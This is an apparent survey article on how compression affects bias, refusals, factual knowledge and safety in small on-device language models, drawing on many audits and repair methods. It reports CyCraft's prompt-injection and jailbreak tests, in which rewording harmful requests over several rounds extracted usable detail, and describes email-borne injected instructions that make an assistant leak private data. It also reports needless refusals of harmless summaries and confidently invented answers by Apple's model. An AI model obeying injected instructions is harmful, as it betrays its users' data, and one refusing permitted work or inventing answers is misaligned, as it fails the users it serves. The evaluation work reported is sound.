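Ferrara's second test gives clearer signs of damage. It asks a model to continue an article that opens with a stereotype, for example that atheist parents raise children with no moral compass. The original Qwen model refused to continue that article, while the 1-bit model continued the argument. The table gives the percentage of each version's answers that Claude judged to have refused the request or corrected the stereotype.

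| Qwen3.6-27B version | Refused | Corrected | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original, 16 bits | 26.1 | 59.5 | 85.6 |
| Q4, 5.2 bits | 27.4 | 59.6 | 87.0 |
| Q3 | 18.6 | 67.0 | 85.6 |
| IQ2, 2.8 bits | 17.3 | 43.6 | 60.9 |
| IQ1_M | 9.7 | 22.2 | 31.9 |
| 1-bit model, 1.1 bits | 2.9 | 54.4 | 57.3 |

Compression down to about 4 bits per weight changes little. The Q3 build refused less often but corrected the text more often, so counting only refusals would have given a false alarm.

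At 2.8 bits the total fell by 25 points, mostly because the build failed to do the task in 26% of its answers, repeating the opening instead of continuing it. Among the answers that did continue, objections fell by only 3 points. The 1-bit model seldom had this problem, and its rate of endorsing the stereotype was about 20 points higher than the original's. However, Ferrara describes it as a separate low-bit model, so how its makers produced it may matter as much as the rounding. The revision also found that results on some of the short checks change at 2.8 bits and below, which weakens the July claim that those checks miss the damage entirely.

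A human annotator labeled 80 of the English answers. After adjustment for how Ferrara chose the sample, the annotator found that 14.8% of answers endorsed stereotypes, and Claude found 14.1%. The annotator found objections in 47% of answers and Claude in 76%, so Claude's totals for objections in the table are probably too high. Its figures for endorsement are more reliable.

### What the label "4-bit" leaves out

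Like other GGUF files, Ferrara's mixed-precision builds store more bits per weight than their names suggest, in this case 11% to 40% more. The "4-bit" Qwen build stores 5.2 bits per weight, and the "2-bit" build stores 2.8. In the 2-bit build, the layers that hold most of the weights average 2.1 bits, but the attention layers average 3.6 and the output layer 4.5. If a "2-bit" build performs well, the extra bits may be part of the reason.

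In the August article, Ferrara gets this backwards, writing that labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14. Those numbers appear to be the compression ratios themselves, since 16 bits is about 3 times 5.2 bits and 14 times 1.1 bits.

The article's main argument doesn't depend on that figure. A test result strictly applies only to the version tested, and a developer may test a model at 16 bits and then ship a compressed copy. Ferrara therefore asks that any evaluation used for certification specify the precision and configuration of the shipped build, and include open-ended questions in more than one language. Specifying the build takes almost no effort. The refusal experiments are a better reason to require it than the bias results, because refusal behavior changed differently from one 4-bit build to another.

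### Asking the model to reason first

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Doing so roughly halved Qwen's stereotype rate by the small judge's labels, from 4.2% to 2.3% at 5.2 bits and from 7.8% to 3.0% at 1.1 bits. It barely changed Gemma's rate. The judge flagged 18 of 480 answers at 4.9 bits with or without reasoning, and the rate went from 6.9% to 6.4% at 2.2 bits. The reasoning setting was working, since Gemma wrote thousands of characters of reasoning. Ferrara suggests that reasoning helps only if the model reconsiders the stereotype while it reasons.

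All of these figures come from the judge whose results differed from those of the other two, so the size of the benefit in Qwen is uncertain. A developer would have to measure it for each model. On a phone, the extra text also takes time to process and uses battery power.

### Ambiguous questions at five precisions

Multiple-choice tests can detect bias after compression, at least in smaller models. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and the 3.8-billion-weight Phi-3.5-mini at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits. They used 12,148 questions from the bias test BBQ. The text of these questions doesn't say which of two people did something, so the right answer is always that there isn't enough information. Each version answered every question five times, for 911,100 answers in all.

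As precision fell from 16 to 3 bits, the average share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, and the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. Rath and Maliakkal then took the questions on which the original model never chose the stereotype and measured the percentage that got at least one stereotyped answer after compression. The table compares that percentage with the rise in perplexity at 3 bits.

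| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Perplexity at 3 bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 21.1 | +83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 17.7 | +10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 6.0 | +27.5% |

Random sampling doesn't explain these changes. Judging from the averages, when a question changed at 3 bits, the model now chose the stereotype in about nine of ten answers. But the count includes only questions that got worse. On questions where the original model had almost always chosen the stereotype, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 96% to 71%. Phi-3.5-mini's overall rate rose by 13.7 points, which leaves an average rise of about 3 points for the other two models. In those two, stereotyping that disappeared offset much of the new stereotyping. Kaya found similar offsetting changes in refusals.

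For each model and each of five categories, Rath and Maliakkal used a chi-squared test to compare how often the model gave stereotyped answers at 16 and 3 bits. Twelve of the 15 differences were statistically significant, but the average effect (a Cohen's h of 0.18) was just below 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect. The test doesn't account for the fact that both versions answered the same questions. If they counted a model's five answers to one question as independent, as they appear to have done, the differences look more certain than they are.

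In their logistic regression, each bit removed raised the odds of a stereotyped answer by about 2%. At that rate, going from 16 bits to 3 would raise the odds by about 31%, but the averages imply an increase of about 50%. Most of the increase in these models comes in the last step, from 4 bits to 3.

Rath and Maliakkal say that standard quality measures miss this damage. That is fair for Mistral, but Phi-3.5-mini's 83% rise in perplexity would alarm any developer. Perplexity is still a poor way to rank the models by damage, since it rose more in Qwen than in Mistral while far fewer of Qwen's answers changed.

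Ferrara used the same kind of question and found almost no change in a 27-billion-weight model, even at 1.1 bits. Model size probably explains part of the difference. Phi-3.5-mini, the closest of these models in size to those that run on phones, was the worst affected, although Mistral did nearly as badly with almost twice as many weights.

Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, cite a study of 50 compressed models by Hua and colleagues, in which up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased while the total score stayed the same. Answers that the original model was least certain of switched three to eleven times as often as confident ones. The study also found that models with 14 billion weights were no more stable than those with half a billion.

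### Korean, Arabic and other languages

In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) sent harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic to three models before and after compression. The table gives the percentage of answers that a language model labeled safe.

| Version | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
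| Gemma 7B, original | 92.9 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 93.4 | 43.9 | 55.8 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 93.7 | 45.3 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 78.7 | 6.9 | 15.3 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 87.0 | 74.5 | 72.3 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 87.7 | 80.2 | 77.6 |

In all six 4-bit builds, safety fell more in Korean and Arabic than in English, and for two of the models it hardly changed in English. An English refusal test of the Qwen GPTQ build would show no damage, but its share of safe answers fell by 7 points in Korean and 9 in Arabic. The 8-bit methods usually changed the results by 2 points or less.

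The choice of model affects these results far more than compression does. Before compression, Llama gave safe answers to 83% of the English requests and 15% of the Korean ones, a gap of 68 points. The largest loss from 4-bit compression was 16.5 points.

Some of the lost safe answers were nonsense rather than harmful, and the judge labelled these separately. Llama's GPTQ build also dropped from 76.5% to 34.7% on a multiple-choice safety test in English, so compression may have damaged something more general than its refusals. After compression with SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method, Gemma produced only invalid or irrelevant text, but the classifiers on two English tests scored every answer as a successful attack.

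Bias changed much less across languages. On multiple-choice questions in Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, every working build's bias score stayed within 0.013 of the original model's, on a scale where zero means no bias. In Ferrara's open-ended test, stereotypes appeared in all eight languages. By Claude's labels, the rate rose with compression in Russian, Japanese and Chinese but not in English or German. The requests differed between languages in content as well as wording, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of language.

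Automatic tests may understate the loss of quality that people notice. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Marchisio and colleagues in which compression lowered Japanese scores by 1.7% on automatic benchmarks and by 16.0% when people rated answers to realistic prompts. These studies cover only a few languages, and none tests a build that a phone maker ships.

### Words a model can write but not define

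In October 2026 Singh and colleagues tested whether small models keep the meanings of rare English words. They ran 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion weights, each in several GGUF formats, usually down to Q2_K, on 429 words such as "pusillanimous" and "recondite". One task was to use the word in three sentences, and the other was to define it. A program compared each definition with a list of acceptable synonyms.

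Before compression, Granite-4.0-H-1B, a model with a billion weights, correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. After compression to Q2_K, it replied that "dirge" was not a recognized English word, yet it used the word in every sentence it was asked to write, including one about taking "a dirge through Europe". The table shows how often several models did each task successfully before and after compression to Q2_K.

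| Model | Used the word | Defined it correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 91% → 89% | 84% → 48% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89% → 58% | 82% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% → 53% | 87% → 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96% → 92% | 89% → 77% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 94% → 59% | 91% → 52% |
| Phi-3.5, 3.8B | 97% → 0% | 94% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% → 91% | 90% → 87% |

Every model with a Q2_K build and fewer than 2 billion weights lost between 20% and 67% of its correct definitions. Most models above about 3 billion weights lost 14% or less, though Phi-4-mini was an exception. The Q2_K builds of Phi-3, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5-3B failed at both tasks. These three are official builds in Ollama's model library, and the download page has no warning.

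In the Q4_K_M format, the only model of a billion weights or more to lose a significant share of its definitions was a build of Llama-3.2-1B from another supplier, Unsloth, which lost 5%. Two of the three models below a billion weights lost 8% and 12.5%. Three of the larger models lost 3% to 6% in the slightly smaller Q4_K_S format. Ollama supplies Q4_K_M by default for several popular models, so users get a 2-bit build of those only if they look for one.

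Two checks suggest that rare meanings are more fragile. At Q2_K, the Granite model lost 44% of its definitions of rare words but only 12% of its definitions of common words, and the smaller loss could be due to chance. Six of seven small models were also more likely to lose a word's definition the rarer the word was. The scoring looks sound, since a language model that graded all 98,409 definitions as a check found losses of similar size and agreed with a human reviewer on 62 of 65.

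But Singh and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues in which compressing models with 8 to 9 billion weights did more damage to answers about well-known people and things than to answers about obscure ones.

Perplexity was again a poor indicator of the damage from compression. It rose by similar amounts in Granite-4.0-H-1B (47.6%) and Qwen2.5-7B (44.7%), but Granite lost 44% of its definitions and Qwen lost less than 4%. Perplexity did reveal the one unusable build on which Singh and colleagues measured it, rising from 9 to almost 22,000.

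Like Apple's Core Advanced, two of the models store many more weights than they use for each token. Both kept at least 91% of their definitions at Q2_K, although they activate only 1 to 1.5 billion weights at a time. This suggests that the number of stored weights matters more for retaining knowledge than the number in use, though two models are thin evidence.

### Questions about medicine and law

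Many medical and legal terms are rare in ordinary text, so a heavily compressed small model could use the name of a condition or legal remedy fluently but explain it wrongly. A reader who didn't know the term would have no reason to doubt the answer. Singh and colleagues raise this risk for fields where getting a term's meaning wrong has consequences, but they tested general vocabulary and asked no medical or legal questions, so their loss rates don't measure how often a model would get such advice wrong.

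On these results, a 2-bit GGUF file of a model below 2 billion weights is a bad choice for explaining technical terms, even if its English reads well. Q4_K_M files of models with at least a billion weights show no comparable sign of trouble, but that only means they stay close to the original model, which may itself contain little medical or legal knowledge. Before compression, the models' scores on rare words ranged from 62% to 94%, although the strict scoring rejected some correct answers.

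An assistant also needs to recognize when a question about a symptom or a contract gives too little information to answer. The fall in "unknown" answers at 3 bits is a reason to test that ability after compression. Rath and Maliakkal measured the fall only on questions about social groups, so their figures don't show how often a model on a phone would guess at a diagnosis.

These results don't cover Apple's 2-bit model, which the company trained to work at that precision. It lost only about three points on MMLU, so it kept most of its general knowledge. MMLU includes medicine and law, but Apple doesn't publish separate scores for them, so the loss in either could be larger than the average.

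## Independent tests of assistants already on phones

Those experiments mostly used open models that the researchers had compressed themselves, so the results can't show how a phone maker's own build behaves. A few outside groups have instead sent test prompts to the models that come with phones and laptops. Most chose Apple's on-device model, which Apple opened to app developers in 2025 and which anyone with a recent Mac can query.

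### Bias in summaries by Apple's model

The largest of these tests is AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases*, published in February 2026. The nonprofit asked Apple's model to summarize short texts and checked whether the summaries treated groups of people differently. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the researchers wrote 200 fictional news stories, made four versions of each with a different stated ethnicity for the protagonist, and had the model summarize every version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries. The protagonist's ethnicity appeared in 53% of summaries about White people, 64% about Black people, 86% about Hispanic people and 89% about Asian people.

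Because the stories were otherwise the same, the ethnic label must account for the difference. AppleInsider interprets this as the model treating White as the norm, but the model may have learned the pattern from English-language news, which seldom labels people as White. Either way, a reader sees "a Hispanic man" in one summary and "a man" in another, although both original texts named an ethnicity.

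When the model summarized 200 real BBC headlines, it kept women's first names in 80% of summaries and men's in 69%. This is weaker evidence if the headlines were about different men and women, since a well-known politician may need only a surname.

AI Forensics also built about 70,000 scenarios with two people in different professions and a pronoun that could refer to either. In an invented example, "The surgeon phoned the nurse because she was running late," either person could be late, and a faithful summary has to keep that ambiguity. Apple's model tied the pronoun to one of the two people in 77% of summaries, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. Out of 100 summaries, about 52 followed the stereotype, about 25 went against it and 23 kept the ambiguity. Random guesses would have split the 77 evenly, so stereotypes account for about 13 of the 52. The bigger fault is that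 in all 77 summaries, the model specified something the original text left open.

It isn't clear how many summaries these percentages are based on. AI Forensics reports 70,000 scenarios, but The Decoder and AppleInsider both say the whole analysis covered "more than 10,000" summaries. Even a sample of 1,000 would give the 77% a margin of error of about 3 points, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding.

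A third experiment used 900 ambiguous scenarios about other social traits, including age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. In one, the text said that one of two clients had tested positive, and the model attributed the result to the client described as gay. In another, it identified the panelist of short stature as the one who didn't know the topic. The model invented an association in 15% of cases, and 72% of those matched a common prejudice.

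AI Forensics ran the same scenarios through Gemma3-1B, an open Google model about a third the size of Apple's. Gemma invented associations in 6% of cases, and 59% of those were stereotyped. If each model summarized each scenario once, Apple's produced about 97 stereotyped associations and Gemma about 32. A model this small can evidently avoid most of these errors, although Gemma may have done so partly by copying more of the original wording. The difference between the stereotyped shares, 72% for Apple's model and 59% for Gemma, is less certain because Gemma's figure is based on only about 54 invented associations.

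Neither The Decoder nor AppleInsider reports a reply from Apple.

### The developer framework and the real notifications

AI Forensics built an app on Apple's Foundation Models framework and gave the model synthetic messages to summarize, rather than testing notifications on a phone. Outside apps can't use the adapter that Apple adds for its own summaries, so the percentages describe roughly what a third-party messaging app would get if it used Apple's model for summaries. The adapter might make Apple's notification summaries more faithful, or they might have the same problems.

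AI Forensics also acknowledges that its texts are artificial and that real messages may not contain such ambiguous pronouns. The 77% error rate applies to sentences designed to be ambiguous, and the error probably affects a far smaller share of ordinary notifications.

Anyone could test the real feature by sending ambiguous messages to an iPhone and reading the summaries on its lock screen. The work would be slow, but 400 messages would be enough to measure an error rate near 15% to within about 3.5 percentage points.

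The consumer group Which? looked at real notifications for *Apple vs Google vs Samsung* (2025), and its lab judged the summaries on an iPhone 16 Pro Max correct, even when messages contained idioms such as "break a leg". Which? was testing usefulness rather than bias, and it doesn't say how many summaries it checked. If 15% of summaries were wrong, a lab that read a dozen would still have about a one-in-seven chance of seeing no errors.

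Testers who use the finished features also have to check which model they are testing. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) traced where a Mac running macOS 15.4 sent its requests. The local model wrote the automatic previews in the Mail app, but pressing "Summarize" in the same app sent the email to Apple's servers. Rewriting and changes of tone ran locally, while smart replies did not. The system routes each request without notifying the user, and it has no local-only setting.

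Dittmar and colleagues also tested the server model for bias. When given identical résumés under different names, it declined to choose between the candidates, and when forced to choose, it always picked the first. This doesn't contradict AI Forensics' findings, because the two groups tested different models. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025) examined local features (rewriting and three tone options) as a defense against models that infer personal details from someone's writing.

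### Invented answers and needless refusals

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) used the same developer framework to test how reliable Apple's model is. They asked it 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about something that doesn't exist, which it should decline or correct. They also had it summarize 310 harmless emails, news items and technical texts. The table shows the results, in percent, for Apple's model and three open models of similar size. "Grounded" means a judge model found the summary supported by the text.

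| Model | Invented an answer | Refused a harmless summary | Summaries grounded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Apple's on-device model | 69.1 | 18.4 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.4 | 0.0 | 81.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7 | 0.0 | 74.3 |
| Ministral-3B | 7.3 | 0.0 | 68.1 |

The test method may exaggerate the gap in the first column. Pandey and colleagues counted an invented answer only if the model rated its confidence at 80 or more out of 100. Apple's model almost always rates its confidence at about 99, so its invented answers counted, while those a rival rated below 80 did not. The researchers also ran Apple's model with guided generation, in which it fills in a form, and queried the rivals through an online service. A form with a space for an answer may encourage a model to supply one. Many apps use such forms, however, so users could still encounter the setup that produced the 69%.

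Apple's lead in grounded summaries also needs adjusting for refusals. Its model summarized only 81.6% of the texts, and its 86.2% groundedness rate presumably covers just those. If so, Apple's model produced grounded summaries for about 70% of all the texts, compared with 81% for Gemma and 74% for Llama.

Pandey and colleagues then turned on Apple's permissive setting, which changed the outcome for only one text in 304. They conclude that the refusals don't come from a badly chosen setting. But the permissive setting has no effect on guided generation. If they used guided generation for the summaries, as they did for most of the audit, the test doesn't show what the setting would do for plain text.

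On about 2,900 factual questions, Apple's model gave a confident wrong answer 67.9% of the time. Gemma's rate was 66.0%, so the strict marking, which required an exact match, probably explains part of both results. More worryingly, users can't spot the errors. Pandey and colleagues trained a program to tell right answers from wrong ones using 15 visible features, such as length, hedging and stated confidence. It scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

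Having an app ask the same question five times and answer only if the replies agreed helped much more. The rate of invented answers to 76 false-premise questions fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. On factual questions, the share of answers that were right rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, but the app answered only 28.2% of the questions. Generating five replies also uses more battery power and usually takes longer than generating one.

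### CyCraft's attacks on the first beta

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker tries to make a model ignore its developer's instructions. In June 2025 the security company CyCraft tested Apple's system against such attacks on the first developer beta of macOS 26. CyCraft's *A First Look* reports that the system blocked 70.4% of 196 attempts, compared with 55.1% for Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen3-4B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano each blocked 69.5%, or about two fewer attempts than Apple's system.

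CyCraft counted an attempt as blocked if either the model or Apple's guardrails stopped it. That is the right measure for a product, since the user is protected either way, but the rival models presumably had no separate filter. The same caveat applies to CyCraft's 2,280 jailbreak prompts, on which Apple scored 99.5% and Llama 92.9%, because Apple's filters stopped most of those prompts before the model wrote anything.

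Rewording harmful requests over several rounds worked better than a single attempt. CyCraft had another model reword 50 requests this way, and 13 eventually led to technical detail that CyCraft's reviewers thought an attacker might use.

CyCraft also tested Apple's advice that developers use capital letters for important words in their safety rules. The share of injection attempts blocked rose from 70.4% to 76.0%, about 11 more out of 196. CyCraft recommends the technique, but a gain that small could be due to chance.

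CyCraft sells security services, so it benefits from public concern about AI attacks, although its assessment of Apple was largely favorable. Apple has since replaced the beta that CyCraft tested, so these figures are now mainly a record of the system's early performance.

### Gemini Nano, Phi Silica and Galaxy AI

Few comparable tests cover other makers' assistants. No outside study appears to have measured bias, invented claims or refusals in Gemini Nano on Android phones, Samsung's Galaxy AI, or Phi Silica, a small Microsoft model built into some Windows laptops.

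Most independent testing of phone assistants is product journalism. 9to5Google's *Pixel AI Notification Summaries start rolling out* reports that Gemini Nano writes the summaries on Google's phones and that the feature is off by default. In Android Authority's *After two months with the Pixel 10's newest AI feature*, a reviewer who expected summaries as poor as Apple's found them better than feared. Such a review can reveal frequent, obvious mistakes, but it is unlikely to reveal that summaries mention some ethnicities more than others, because one person's messages rarely include four versions of the same story that differ by ethnicity.

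Android Faithful reports that Samsung's Notification Highlights also use Gemini Nano. A test of that model could inform users of both Samsung and Google phones, although each company may give it different instructions. Which? found the summaries of articles and emails good on all three phones it compared, but it had to use the Gemini app on Google's phone, so its result for that phone isn't evidence about Gemini Nano.

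The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes Microsoft's own safety tests of small models related to Phi Silica. A separate group within Microsoft also tried to get the models to produce harmful content, content about self-injury, and exploits. These tests covered the original models, so they don't show how Phi Silica behaves on a laptop.

### How much harm a small model can do

One could argue that the shortage of tests matters little because phone models are too weak to be dangerous. The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse. A model with 3 billion weights has limited knowledge, and Apple states that it did not design its model of that size to be a chatbot for general world knowledge. Most built-in features summarize or rewrite text the user already has. A criminal would gain very little by getting past a phone's filters, because they can download a larger open model with its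 refusals removed.

Recent tests support the claim that these assistants have limited ability. *HandsOnAid* (November 2026) tested a small fine-tuned model as a first-aid assistant, running it at 4 bits on a Pixel 7 Pro in airplane mode. On the faster of two settings, it took about 15 seconds to write a 48-word answer. The project's best configuration scored 2.51 out of 5 for its answers. The judges gave a 5 to every reference answer included as a check, so the low score wasn't simply due to harsh grading.

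This is a good argument for worrying less about whether a summarizing tool can be tricked into explaining a crime. CyCraft's 13 successes out of 50 are less alarming if the same details are available from a stronger model or a search engine. The argument still holds as phone models improve, as long as the best open models stay ahead of them. But it assumes a determined person who would look elsewhere. Someone in distress may ask whatever assistant is at hand, so refusals and careful answers about self-harm still matter on a weak model.

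The argument does not apply to mistakes, which cause harm because the model lacks ability. A first-aid assistant that scores 2.51 is dangerous to an injured person who follows its advice, even if it would be useless to a criminal. Mistakes in summaries also affect people who never asked the model anything. AppleInsider puts the number of devices using Apple Intelligence in the hundreds of millions. If 200 million phones each summarized ten notifications a day, and one summary in 10,000 made a false claim about someone, the phones would produce 200,000 false claims a day. Apple had already switched off its news summaries after some contained made-up headlines, but summaries of personal messages continued.

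Assistants that can read private data and take actions can also be tricked into leaking that data. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes Apple's June 2026 demonstration, in which Siri searched a user's messages for a mention of coconut cookies and drafted an invitation to a group chat. The programmer Simon Willison warns about assistants that can read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out. A stranger could hide instructions in an email, and the assistant might follow them and send private data away. The attack uses the assistant's access to the phone and doesn't require the model to supply specialist knowledge. In 2025 the company Aim Security found such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a cloud assistant, and Microsoft fixed it before anyone was known to have exploited it.

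Mint Security's *Beware of the tiny agents in your browser* found that the limited ability of Gemini Nano, a small model, did not protect users of two browser agents that the firm had built itself.

Running a model on the phone does not remove the privacy risk. In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026) point out that a local assistant can still combine data from several apps, store what it infers and delegate tasks. Chung and Badhe, who work at Google, assessed Apple's models, Gemini Nano and Microsoft's Recall from public documents, without testing them. The documents did not make clear how the systems control an assistant's workflows. Apple's servers handle the new Siri's more complex requests, so some of the risk comes from its cloud models. Scientific American reported in June that no independent researchers had yet tested the new Siri in real-world use.

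Phone models are also getting larger and doing more. Apple's 20-billion-weight model already produces the phone's more expressive voices. Listeners in *Memory Efficient Audio Synthesis with Decoupled Temporal Depth Diffusion Transformers* (2026) rated those voices 4.15 on average, compared with 3.87 for Apple's previous system, with the largest gain in conversational speech. A better voice may make a wrong answer more convincing, but the listeners rated only how the speech sounded.

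### Faults in a product and faults from compression

Product tests include parts of the system that laboratory builds leave out. CyCraft's prompts had to pass Apple's filters, and Pandey and colleagues measured refusals that app developers encounter. A researcher who compresses Llama can't reproduce those filters or refusals, because Apple's filters and training are not public.

A product test can't show whether compression caused a fault. That would require giving the same prompts to Apple's 2-bit build and its 16-bit original, which Apple does not release. Gemma3-1B is a poor substitute because it also differs from Apple's model in size, training data and training method. Ferrara's results suggest that the bias may come from training, because the uncompressed Qwen model produced nearly as many stereotypes as the 1-bit one.

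Product tests also go out of date when the maker updates the model. Pandey and colleagues did not record which operating system build or version they tested, so nobody can repeat their audit exactly. Apple released new operating systems on September 14, 2026, after all of these tests. In *Foundation Models*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the developer of a health app reports that the model refused every request to summarize users' own glucose and menstrual data in the second beta of iOS 27, although the same code had worked on the same phone under iOS 26. The permissive setting did not help, because the model itself was refusing. A reply describes the same behavior in a journaling app. Both reports concern a beta, and Apple may have fixed the problem before release. As of early December, no outside test of bias, invented answers or refusals in the released 2026 models appears to be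 public.

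## Trials of repairs and of filters that run on the device

A developer whose compressed model answers too many harmful requests can repair the model's weights or add a filter around the model. A repair needn't slow the phone down, but the developer has to redo it for every new build. A filter works with any model, including one whose refusals someone has sabotaged, but it uses memory and time on every request and sometimes blocks a harmless one.

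### Retraining a compressed model to refuse

Chen and colleagues followed their audit with a repair, Q-resafe, which trains the compressed build to reply as the original did. It has three steps:

1. Send the same prompts to the original and the build, and label the original's reply as the better one. Nobody has to grade the replies, and the prompts can be ordinary conversations.
2. Score each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would affect the model's error. A weight of 0.40 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.008, while a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 0.30 scores 0.015, so the smaller weight ranks higher. The top-scoring weights count as safety-critical. The program repeats the scoring during training, because the ranking changes.
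3. Train the build with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better reply more likely and the worse one less likely. Only the safety-critical weights change, and the program rounds the changes to the build's own format.

Chen and colleagues varied the share of weights that the repair could change in a 4-bit build of Llama 2 7B Chat. The original model answers 0.3% of harmful requests and scores 6.65 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades a model's replies out of 10.

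| Share of weights updated | Harmful requests answered | MT-Bench | GPU hours |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 42.2% | 6.4 | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 7.3 | 2.1 |

The repair works well here, but the table gives little support to the idea that refusal depends on a small set of weights. Changing 20% of the model's weights left far more harmful answers than changing 60%, and changing all of them gave the best scores. Selecting weights mostly saves computing time. In another comparison, ordinary DPO reduced the rate of harmful answers to 1.5% in 9.6 GPU hours, while Q-resafe reduced it to 1.6% in 1.2 GPU hours.

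On Gemma 7B, a 4-bit build repaired with Q-resafe answered 10.1% of harmful requests, close to the original's 9.2%. Unrepaired 4-bit builds whose extra training used ordinary conversations answered 21% to 39%. The repair was less complete at lower precision. At 2 bits, the repaired Llama build still answered 12.4%, compared with 37% to 82% for builds made with the other methods.

Much of the damage in these builds probably came from extra training during compression, so Q-resafe's best results are weaker evidence of how well it would repair damage from rounding alone. The higher MT-Bench scores may also come from the additional training. MT-Bench doesn't measure over-refusal, so to test for it a developer would need to send the repaired build harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

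### Choosing a less harmful pattern of rounding errors

A developer can also try to protect refusals while compressing the model. Newer methods extend AWQ's rescaling of important weights by using whole matrices of adjustable numbers. These adjustments don't change the model's output before rounding, but they do change the errors that rounding adds. Kaya's experiments suggest that the pattern of these errors can push a model toward or away from refusal, so it makes sense to look for adjustments that preserve refusals.

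Most methods look for the pattern that keeps the build's output closest to the original's. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add a second aim, which is to keep the build away from the base model, the version that existed before its maker trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. (PTQ is post-training quantization.) The method adjusts the matrices to minimize

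$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{orig}}\,\|\,p_{\text{build}}) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_{\text{build}}),$$

where each $p$ is a model's set of probabilities for the next token, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum p\ln(p/q)$ measures how far $q$ is from $p$. The first term covers the 500 tokens that the original considers most likely. The second covers the 500 tokens on which the original and the base model differ most, which is where safety training is likely to have had a large effect. Wee and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.75.

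Suppose a model has only two possible first words in reply to a harmful request. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Base model | Original | Build A | Build B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Sorry" | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| "Sure" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Distance from the original | | 0 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| Distance from the base model | | 1.36 | 0.83 | 2.08 |
| Loss at $\alpha = 0.75$ | | −1.02 | −0.59 | −1.53 |

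An ordinary compression method would score the two builds almost the same, because they are about equally far from the original. The contrastive loss is much lower for B, whose error makes refusal more likely.

In this example, build B would have a loss of −2.05, lower than the −1.36 for an exact copy of the original, so the method can reward a build for refusing more than the original did. Wee and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that an exact match gives the lowest possible loss when $\alpha$ is 1 and the loss covers every token. In their own trials with $\alpha$ at 1, two versions of the loss that chose tokens less selectively raised perplexity from about 8 to more than 69,000. Their final version stayed stable, but it still needs a test for over-refusal.

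The test used 4 bits for both the weights and the activations, a harsher setting than compressing the weights alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on SafetyBench and includes OSTQuant, the strongest rival method, for comparison.

| Model | Original | OSTQuant | Contrastive loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

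A Llama model with its refusals removed matched the normal model on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, so SafetyBench scores are weak evidence about harmful answers. Wee and colleagues also measured replies to harmful requests for Qwen2 7B, and their build had the lowest attack success rate of the compressed versions they compared. This evidence is more relevant, but it covers only one model.

The largest gain, on Llama 3.1 8B, may be partly a result of tuning. In trials on that model, the SafetyBench score was 58.1 with $\alpha$ at 0.5, 60.1 at 0.75 and 59.0 at 1. On the other two models in the table, the same settings beat OSTQuant by 0.8 and 0.3 points.

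Compressing Llama 2 7B with this method took 26 minutes on one data-center GPU, only 4 more than with OSTQuant. The average score on 11 ordinary tests also differed little from OSTQuant's. It was 0.2 points higher for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.1 points lower for Llama 2 7B.

### Repairing a model that an app developer has retrained

App developers often fine-tune a model on their own task before they compress it, and this can weaken the model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the compression step to restore those refusals.

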